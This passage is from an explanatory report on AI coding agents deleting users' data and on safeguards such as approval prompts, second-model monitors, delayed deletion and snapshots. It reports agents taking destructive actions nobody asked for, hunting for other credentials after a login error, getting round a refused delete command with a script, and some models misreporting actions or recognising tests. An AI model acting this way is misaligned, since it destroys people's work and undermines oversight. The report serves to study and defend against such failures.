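The speed of a command hardly matters when nobody is watching. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had asked Claude to renumber pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Baude returned from lunch to a message in which Claude admitted the mistake, the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва reports in *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, dates the deletion to 4 November and explains that Dropbox had kept earlier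 versions where Claude could not reach them.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a survey of AI accidents by the security company Cyera (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), describes a similar bug report in which Claude Code deleted large parts of a user's Windows C: drive during about 40 minutes unattended.

Shlegeris belongs only partly in this group, because he came back in time to prevent the failure and let the agent carry on.

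In the third group, more time would have helped only a person who knew what to check. In the Supabase case, for example, Antipov reports that the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, the program Prisma can use a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the live database's address for the shadow database, and Prisma reset all 22 tables.

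Programmers usually use "diff" to mean a comparison, which does not normally delete anything. Even with an approval prompt, a user would have had to know what Prisma does to a shadow database and recognise that the address belonged to the live database to spot the danger. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site.

The fourth group contains the strongest evidence against the claim that speed caused the losses. The deletions of Yue's email and the Mythic Society's archive each lasted minutes, and the first attempts to stop them failed. In both cases, more would have been saved if people had responded faster, but also if the first attempt to stop the deletion had worked.

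### How quickly drivers take back control

The 10-second response time is an assumption. The closest large set of measurements covers drivers taking control of cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, most of them in driving simulators. It defined takeover time as the time from a warning or hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

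The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

Several conditions changed the time drivers needed to take over by a second or more. Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer on average when they were holding a device such as a phone. They were 1.00 second faster the second time they took over than the first. In a small number of studies, they were 1.41 seconds faster with a warning sound than with a purely visual warning. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency.

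By these measures, someone supervising an agent is often in the slower conditions. A destructive command usually appears as another line of text, with no sound or sign of urgency, and most users have never had to stop one.

Average takeover times also understate how long the slowest drivers need. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with a minority of drivers taking far longer than the average. It warns that a system designed around the mean leaves those drivers too little time. An earlier review, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another judged 10 seconds adequate.

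The next table applies three response times to the losses with the clearest durations. Except for PocketOS, each figure is the share of the eventual loss that would have happened by the time the stop took effect, assuming the agent's command deleted data at a constant rate.

| Loss | Stop after 2.72 seconds (average driver) | Stop after 10 seconds | Stop after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 9 seconds | In time only if Railway had not yet accepted the request | Too late | Too late |
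| Codex project folder, 14 seconds | 19% | 71% | 100% |
| Craig's project, 103 seconds | 3% | 10% | 58% |
| Mythic Society's archive, 4 minutes | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| Cursor user's C: drive, 22 minutes | Under 1% | Under 1% | 5% |

In the two shortest incidents, someone who hesitated for a few seconds would have been too late to intervene. In the case of the Cursor user's C: drive, someone who took a full minute to react could still have prevented most of the loss, if they were at the screen and realised what was happening.

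### Why judging a command should take longer

A takeover warning alerts the driver that they need to act, and braking and steering are well-practised responses. An agent's user normally gets no warning and has to spot one dangerous command among many harmless ones. This means reading the command, working out what it will affect, and comparing that with what they asked for.

A user who reads four words a second would need 3 seconds to read a 12-word command, which is longer than the average driver's total response time. Looking up a variable such as `$HOME` could add a minute or more.

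The driving studies also measure only up to the driver's first action, whereas the response time for an agent includes the time until the stop takes effect. For Yue, that added at least two minutes.

A user could respond almost as quickly as a driver by cancelling every command that contains a word like "delete". This would have stopped PocketOS's request if the user had reacted before Railway accepted it. It would also have interrupted Craig's script, although deleting the old copy was part of the job. But it would have missed `prisma migrate diff`, which contains no such word, and a user who cancelled every ordinary clean-up would get little use from the agent.

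### An engineer who noticed within seconds (GitLab, January 2017)

Years before anyone used agents like these, a person deleted the live database of GitLab, a code-hosting service. On the evening of 31 January 2017, GitLab's standby database, a copy kept ready in case the main one fails, had stopped receiving updates. To repair it, engineers had to empty its data folder and recopy everything from the main database.

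GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the copying program seemed to hang because it was waiting silently for the main server. This was normal, but GitLab's instructions did not mention it. One engineer thought leftover files might be the problem and deleted the data folder again. He meant to do this on the standby server, `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`, but he was logged in to the main one, `db1.cluster.gitlab.com`.

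GitLab published two slightly different accounts of how the engineer stopped the deletion. In the first, published the day after the deletion (GitLab, 2017), he noticed his mistake "after a second or two" and ended the deletion, but only about 4.5 GB of around 300 GB remained. According to the postmortem, he stopped it a second or two after noticing, but the postmortem does not give the time he took to notice. If both accounts are right, the deletion ran for about two to four seconds and removed about 98.5% of the data.

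Deletion can be that fast because the time it takes depends mostly on the number of files. GitLab's database program, PostgreSQL, normally divides large tables into files of up to 1 GB, so most of the 300 GB could have been in a few hundred files. The Cursor user's C: drive probably held far more files, and smaller ones, which may be why deleting 200 GB there took so much longer. The amount of data being deleted is therefore a poor guide to how long someone has to stop the deletion.

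The engineer was at the keyboard, recognised the mistake and stopped the command about as fast as anyone could. His case meets all the conditions for speed defeating oversight, but no agent case is known to meet them all.

GitLab had five methods of backing up or copying its data, and none was working reliably or had been set up for this database. One backup program had been failing because it was the wrong version, and the mail server had rejected its error messages. GitLab restored a snapshot that the same engineer had happened to make for a test about six hours before the deletion. Copying it back took about 18 hours. The company lost roughly six hours of changes, including at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 new user accounts.

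### What is different when an agent does it

A delete command runs equally fast whether a person or an agent starts it. People and agents both delete things to clear a fault, as the GitLab engineer did and as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon. People also choose the wrong server, rely on backups they have not tested, and misplace quotation marks.

Adversa AI, a security company, reaches a similar view based on nine cases over fourteen months in which coding agents destroyed data. It argues that the model's intention was usually correct and that details such as quotation marks and the tilde caused the damage. It also estimates that users had turned off safeguards in perhaps half of the cases. The first point fits the erased Windows drives well, but it fits PocketOS and Shlegeris's desktop less well. Nobody had asked for a deletion at PocketOS or an upgrade on Shlegeris's desktop, where the agent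 was asked to find the computer's address and went on to replace its operating system's kernel.

Another difference is that the person supervising an agent did not write the command. The GitLab engineer knew which server he had meant, so he could spot his mistake by glancing at the server's name. Grigorev had to judge a command that the agent had chosen, and he didn't know that the state file it relied on had changed.

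Agents also let destructive work continue while nobody is there. A person who types a delete command is at the keyboard when it starts, though they may leave before it finishes. Baude was at lunch, and the Cursor user noticed the damage about an hour after the command began.

The GitLab engineer could also report what he had noticed and when. An agent's explanation is less reliable, as Lemkin and Gupta found when their agents told them that data was gone although it was still recoverable.

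### How often agents take irreversible actions

Incident reports cannot give an accident rate because they omit the times agents worked without causing damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines ordinary use instead. It analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API and, separately, sessions in Claude Code, where researchers could follow a task from start to finish. The data covers late 2025 and early 2026.

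Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, or about 8,000 of the total. At that average rate, an agent that made 1,000 tool calls would take eight irreversible actions. Most of the irreversible actions were probably harmless, since the category includes sending an email to a customer, which may be what the user wanted.

The figure is also uncertain because Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the data by hand. A single tool call rarely shows whether backups exist, so a request like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would have looked irreversible.

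The same study found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. That figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The sample may also include tests in which no real data was at risk.

In Claude Code, the researchers measured how supervision changed as people gained experience:

| Measure | Newer users | More experienced users |
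|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which everything runs without manual approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends to mean that experienced users approve fewer actions in advance and instead step in more often while the agent is working. This is plausible, although the company notes that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks.

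The interruption rate shows that people often stop agents successfully, but perhaps few of these interruptions prevented a loss. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The published list of common reasons, which is not exhaustive, has no separate entry for stopping a destructive command.

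A user also has to be present to intervene. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to keep watching, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Claude Code's default settings have changed since then, so the approval figures may no longer describe its users.

### Counting the incidents

Halamish and Tokarev provide the most detailed incident count. They collected 7,246 records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on the AI Incident Database, the OECD's tracker, the security press and online forums. They sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm without an attacker. They classify 65 incidents as deletion and code destruction.

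These figures come from Cyera, which sells products for controlling what agents can do with data. They are also hard to reconcile, because the three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 rather than 188 or 344. Some categories include incidents very different from an agent running commands, such as driverless taxis stopping in the road.

The survey found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a steep rise from December. Halamish and Tokarev link this rise to the spread of coding agents. The rise does not show that agents became more dangerous to each user. According to Anthropic, the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone, which would have doubled the number of accidents even if the rate per user had stayed the same.

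The public catalogues are independent of the companies that sell protection, but collect individual reports and do not measure how often agents are used. They also repeat errors in those reports, as they did with Lemkin's and Gupta's recovered data.

### Which losses become public

Many accidents probably never reach a catalogue. Halamish and Tokarev expect companies to keep quiet about losses they contained quickly, and some may not notice the damage at all. Outsiders would not normally hear of such accidents, but Anthropic has published a few examples adapted from its internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a project's code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

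Software engineer Sutter writes in *Poll* that he regularly hears from different companies about agents that unexpectedly deleted production data. His account is hearsay and doesn't include a rate, but it supports the view that public counts are too low.

The fastest losses also get more publicity. ITPro put PocketOS's nine seconds in its headline, *Nine seconds was all it took*, and IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) said that an agent had erased the company's data "in seconds". The much slower deletion of the Cursor user's C: drive is better logged but known mainly from a bug report. A reader who followed only the news would conclude that agents nearly always destroy data too quickly for anyone to react.

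Interest in such stories can also lead people to blame an AI agent for a loss it may not have caused. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) made clear that the claim came from unnamed sources, who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) treated the agent's role as disputed from the first day.

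The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that editors had to recut the season, delaying it until 2027. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error and no involvement of AI. TV4's programme director also blamed a failed backup and said the raw footage had survived. TV4 was investigating its own programme, so its finding is not independent, but it is stronger evidence than the anonymous claim. The loss does not belong in a count of agent incidents unless better evidence appears.

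## Safeguards that lengthen the time to intervene or allow recovery

Software companies already offer approval prompts and backups, and they have started screening agents' commands automatically and training models to attempt fewer destructive ones. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published enough figures to compare some of these safeguards, although both companies sell the products they measured.

### How often people accept a dangerous command

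Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic argues that many people click through the prompts by reflex. If so, users can still block an action but rarely consider doing so.

The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless and someone who read every one carefully would also accept nearly all of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure is weak evidence of how they would treat a dangerous command.

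An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

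The testers weren't risking their own files, so a person with a live database might be more careful. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing the prompts. Even so, the artificial setting alone can't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because it was the same throughout.

Many users have already given up some of their chances to reject a command. Anthropic reports that 62% have used the bypass setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass setting. Others approve every Python command in advance, which is almost as permissive because a Python script can delete files as easily as `rm`.

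The tilde in the LovesWorkin case and `volumeDelete` in the PocketOS case were visible in the commands, but if users of real systems behaved like the testers, only about one in seven would have refused the commands when prompted for approval.

### Asking only about rare, destructive actions

Defenders of approval prompts can reply that the problem is the number of prompts. If the software asked only about actions that appear irreversible, which made up 0.8% of Anthropic's earlier sample, users might read each prompt.

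The experiment supports this only weakly. People refused more often before they had seen many prompts, but even then they accepted about five dangerous commands in six. But the study placed the dangerous command in an ordinary approval prompt among others like it. It did not test a separate warning that appears only before a deletion, which people might treat differently.

The information in the approval prompt probably matters too. A developer guide from Tenten recommends requiring human approval before irreversible actions and showing the target, scope and expected change. Terraform can list its targets in advance, as Grigorev's case showed, but software often can't predict what an arbitrary script will delete without running it. Even if prompts are rare, the agent sits idle when one appears while the user is asleep.

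### A second model that reads the command first

Anthropic describes in detail how the second model in Claude Code's auto mode screens commands:

1. Fixed rules let through tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project folder.
2. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to the second model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands.
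3. The second model first gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the command, it examines the same material again and reasons at length before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user. If nobody is available to ask, it ends the run.

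Withholding the agent's explanations from the second model prevents the agent from persuading it that a deletion is safe. Withholding command output also protects the second model from malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file.

Anthropic tested the system on ordinary actions by its own staff and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| Measure | First answer only | Whole process |
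|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |

The longer review cuts wrong blocks from 85 to 4 per 1,000 ordinary actions, but it lets through some dangerous actions that the quick answer would have stopped. With only 52 cases, the true rate of missed dangerous actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) that Anthropic showed to its testers. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Asking a person to approve every command that auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, but it would also have brought back all the prompts.

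### Commands that look authorised

Anthropic found that the second model had usually identified the danger in the actions it missed, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In one example, the user says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the shared history of the code, although the user did not mention overwriting anything.

Grigorev's case could have gone wrong in the same way. He had asked the agent to delete duplicate resources, and `terraform destroy` could have looked like a way to do that. Craig had asked for a new mirror, so a script that deleted the old one would have looked authorised. The second model could have read that script, but without earlier command output it might not have detected that 614 of the folders were links to live files.

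Auto mode is better suited to PocketOS's case. One of Anthropic's examples of a blocked action is an agent that runs into a login error and starts searching files for other access tokens, which is almost exactly what the PocketOS agent did. A block at that point would have come before the nine-second request. Auto mode would probably also have blocked Shlegeris's upgrade, because the second model is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised.

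Anthropic now gives the second model the project's current status to check before a Git command that could discard unsaved changes runs. A similar check for folder links might have saved Craig's files, but someone has to anticipate each such problem.

Evidence from real use also favours auto mode. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often agents cause such harm overall.

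Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that auto mode can slow the agent and use more of the tokens customers pay for, and it recommends running the agent in an isolated environment even with auto mode on. An agent that is wrongly blocked usually only has to try again, but the wrong blocks that kept the agent from stopping the Mythic Society's deletion were more serious.

OpenAI also uses a second model, called Auto-review, to check certain Codex commands that run outside the sandbox. It monitors the reasoning and actions of agents running its GPT-6 Astra model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that this monitoring system can pause or end the work if the agent makes destructive changes nobody requested, though it sometimes interrupts legitimate work. Such a monitor can respond faster than a person, so it might stop a deletion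 in time to save most of a large folder. But it can't recall a deletion request that a cloud provider has already accepted, so that kind of command has to be checked before it runs.

### Models that attempt fewer destructive actions

Screening matters less if the agent rarely writes a dangerous command. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes tests in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. OpenAI made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when the model should stop and get the user's approval.

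| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Sol, the older model, also scored 0.0% for destructive actions with the policy, so an instruction to ask first can help a good deal when the model follows it. But written instructions failed for Lemkin and Yue, and a test score can't guarantee that the next model will follow them.

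A score of 0.0% also doesn't rule out occasional failures. For example, a model that fails in none of 300 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. These tests used workplace apps, so they are a poor guide to mistakes with shell commands, where a model that never deliberately deletes the wrong file could still do so by misplacing a quotation mark.

OpenAI's simulation of coding work is closer to the cases above. OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff and had both models produce the next step, while another model simulated the results of their commands. A monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks for Astra. But it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which is how the PocketOS agent got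 its token.

Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned one, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes test recognition a less likely explanation for the difference, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

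Another test in the same card began each run just after Auto-review had blocked a command. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command again, while Astra never did. The agent in the story Grigorev repeated also tried to get around a block, by writing a Python script after it was refused `rm -rf`.

The improvement has not been steady. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI later cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had acted without permission and misreported its actions in internal tests. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was scoring about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles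 out of its reports, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such omissions can hinder recovery because a user who doesn't know that a step failed may not look for the damage.

Anthropic describes a similar problem in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, writing that the model sometimes still takes "reckless or destructive actions" to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that the model represents these actions as violations while taking them. If so, better knowledge of the rules would not prevent all of them.

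### Delayed deletion, earlier versions and separate backups

Delayed deletion postpones the point of no return. If the service keeps deleted data for a time D, the intervention window becomes

**W′ = W + D**

The 48-hour delay that Railway now applies would have been ample for Crane, Grigorev and the Cursor user whose C: drive was erased, because all three discovered their losses within about an hour. But a missing database or drive is easy to notice. If an agent deletes a few hundred old customer records, the owner may not find out for weeks, too late for a 48-hour delay to help.

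A longer delay before permanent deletion requires more storage. A service that deletes 50 GB a day and keeps it for 30 days has to store 1,500 GB of unwanted data. An agent trying to free space on a full disk gets none until the delay ends, and a company that has to erase someone's personal data may not be allowed to wait.

The delay also applies only to deletions made through the service that offers it. On a personal computer, `rm` bypasses the Trash, and overwriting a file does not count as deleting it. Versioned storage protects against overwriting by keeping the old contents whenever a program replaces a file. The Cursor user's 883 images were all given the same new name, and versioned storage would have kept them as successive versions of one file. Dropbox's earlier versions saved Baude's lecture notes.

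A separately held backup is a copy stored elsewhere, under a login the agent does not have. It can survive the loss of a whole account, but it is always somewhat out of date. If backups run every T hours and an accident happens at a random moment, the owner loses T/2 hours of changes on average and T at most. With nightly backups, the average loss is 12 hours. When T is too large, the owner may have only a very old copy to restore, as at PocketOS, where the available backup was three months old.

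Restoring a backup also takes time, so an owner who recovers the data may still face a day's interruption. GitLab needed about 18 hours, and DataTalks.Club was without its database for about 24.

### How Replit makes copies quickly

Duplicating every file before each step of an agent's work would be slow. In *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, Replit engineers Brewster and Chávez describe a system that combines near-instant copies of a project's files with databases that keep earlier versions and sandboxes that isolate the agent's work. Devarajan, in an explainer with the same title, dates their post to December 2025 and writes that Replit was already building the system when Lemkin lost his database.

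Storage systems usually make such copies fast by sharing the parts that have not changed. Suppose a project occupies 1,000 blocks of storage. The system keeps a list of which blocks make up the project:

| Step | What the system stores | Blocks in use |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | List A, pointing to 1,000 blocks | 1,000 |
| Snapshot | A copy of list A, called list B | 1,000 |
| Agent changes 3 blocks | 3 new blocks, to which list B now points | 1,003 |
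| User rejects the changes | List A becomes current again | 1,000, once the system discards the new blocks |

A snapshot copies only the list of a project's storage blocks, so it takes little time and space. If the agent deletes the whole project, the project's current list becomes empty, but the snapshot's list still points to all 1,000 original blocks. The project can be recovered as long as the software keeps the agent from deleting the snapshot's list, even if it doesn't recognise the project's deletion as dangerous.

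Replit lets an agent experiment on a separate copy and throw away failed attempts. It originally developed the technique to help people collaborate and try things out, and found that it suited agents too. Lemkin's successful rollback shows that the earlier versions Replit had saved could survive a destructive command, though one recovery is little evidence of how often rollbacks work.

Rolling back a database is harder when it is in use. Suppose an agent damages a shop's database at 2 pm, nobody notices until 5 pm, and customers place 20 orders an hour in the meantime. Restoring the whole database to its 1:59 pm state would repair the damage but remove those 60 orders, so somebody would have to copy them out first and add them back afterwards. Replit avoids part of this problem by keeping the production database separate from the one the agent edits.

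### Rewinding a whole computer

A snapshot of a project's files would not have helped Shlegeris, whose agent changed the operating system. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, observes that after a few steps an agent's changes spread beyond database tables into the rest of the computing environment. It gives the example of an agent that has downloaded the code and installed software while repairing a broken web application in a live development environment.

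DAPLab released two open-source systems for such work. StateFork gives agent software a common way to branch an environment (copy its present state and continue in the copy) or return it to a saved state. Waypoint carries out these operations in the operating system and is meant to make them fast.

A branch can reveal what a command does before it affects anything important. If Craig's agent had worked in a full branch of his computer, the clean-up could have gone as follows:

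1. The software saves the computer's state and creates a branch containing both the mirror and the live project.
2. The agent runs its deletion script in the branch.
3. The software counts 55,550 deleted files, although the mirror had only 7,332 of its own.
4. The user, or an automatic rule, discards the branch. The original files are untouched.

A person can see that the count is wrong without understanding folder links. With the same method, Shlegeris would have seen that his desktop no longer started, if the test had included a restart. The method would also have exposed misplaced quotation marks and the wrong choice of shell.

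But the branch has to be a true copy. If it contains a link to the original files or a working login to a live database, a command run in the branch can destroy the real data. Craig's mirror was meant to be a safe copy. Most people run agents directly on their own computers, where setting up a branch takes more effort than accepting a prompt.

### Emails, payments and other actions outside the snapshot

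Restoring a snapshot cannot undo an email that someone has read, a phone call, or a public post containing a password. An agent can send a correction, and the owner can change the password, but other people have still received the information.

Restoring a snapshot can make a payment problem worse. A talk summarised by AI Engineer, an organiser of conferences for software developers, describes a program that charges a customer and then fails to send the receipt. When the program restarts, it reads a saved record of the charge and goes on to the receipt. If that record is missing, it may charge the customer again. Restoring a snapshot taken before the charge would remove that record.

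The payment company therefore has to provide the protection. The program sends a unique code with each charge, and if the same code arrives twice, the company takes the money only once. This prevents duplicate charges, but it doesn't reverse a payment to the wrong person. The owner needs a refund for that, which may depend on the recipient.

GPT-6 Astra also still gets these actions wrong in OpenAI's workplace tests. With the confirmation policy, the model took no destructive actions but made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases and sent unauthorised messages in 1.4%. A person has to approve such actions beforehand, or the service has to delay them, as some email programs do for a few seconds after the user presses Send.

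### Choosing between approval and reversibility

Some argue that a person should approve every destructive action beforehand, while others would let agents work at full speed and make their actions reversible. The next table applies both approaches to some of the losses above, assuming that the user reads the approval prompt carefully and that the agent cannot delete the backup copy.

| Loss | Would a careful user have refused? | Would a second model have blocked it? | Would a recent copy have saved the data or system? |
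|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's desktop | If he compared the upgrade with his request | Probably | Yes |
| Lemkin's database | Doubtful, because `db:push` looks routine | Probably, if it still had the freeze | Yes |
| 883 images | Only with a dry run | Doubtful | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club | With a list of targets | Unclear | Yes |
| PocketOS | Yes | Probably, at the search for tokens | Yes |
| Cursor user's C: drive | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
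| Craig's project | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |

Backup copies look effective in these incidents partly because all of them involved lost data or damage to a computer. Copies would look less effective in a set of incidents involving mistaken payments.

A rough calculation shows how the safeguards compare for data. Suppose agents issue 1,000 dangerous commands, people and auto mode catch them at the rates in Anthropic's experiment, and a separate backup works 95% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration:

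| Safeguard | Commands that run | Permanent losses without backup | Permanent losses with backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Person approves | 864 | 864 | 43 |
| Auto mode | 110 | 110 | About 6 |
| Auto mode and person | 104 | 104 | About 5 |

On these assumptions, a backup alone prevents more permanent losses than either kind of review. Adding auto mode to the backup prevents most of the remaining losses, and adding human review as well makes little difference. But without review, all 1,000 commands run, and each may disrupt a business for days even if the owner recovers the data, as happened at PocketOS.

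Supporters of requiring approval can fairly object that backups fail too, as GitLab's did. The 95% in the table is realistic only for someone who regularly tests the backup, as Grigorev now does every night.

For ordinary data, the evidence still favours keeping recoverable copies over requiring approval, because a copy works even when the user is asleep, misreads the command or has already accepted many prompts. Requiring approval for every deletion would add routine prompts, which people stop reading. Human approval is more useful where a copy can't help, such as before a payment, a message to outsiders or the deletion of the backups themselves. These actions should be rare enough for a person to check the target each time.

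Anthropic similarly argues for replacing approval prompts with auto mode, but in the same post advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.
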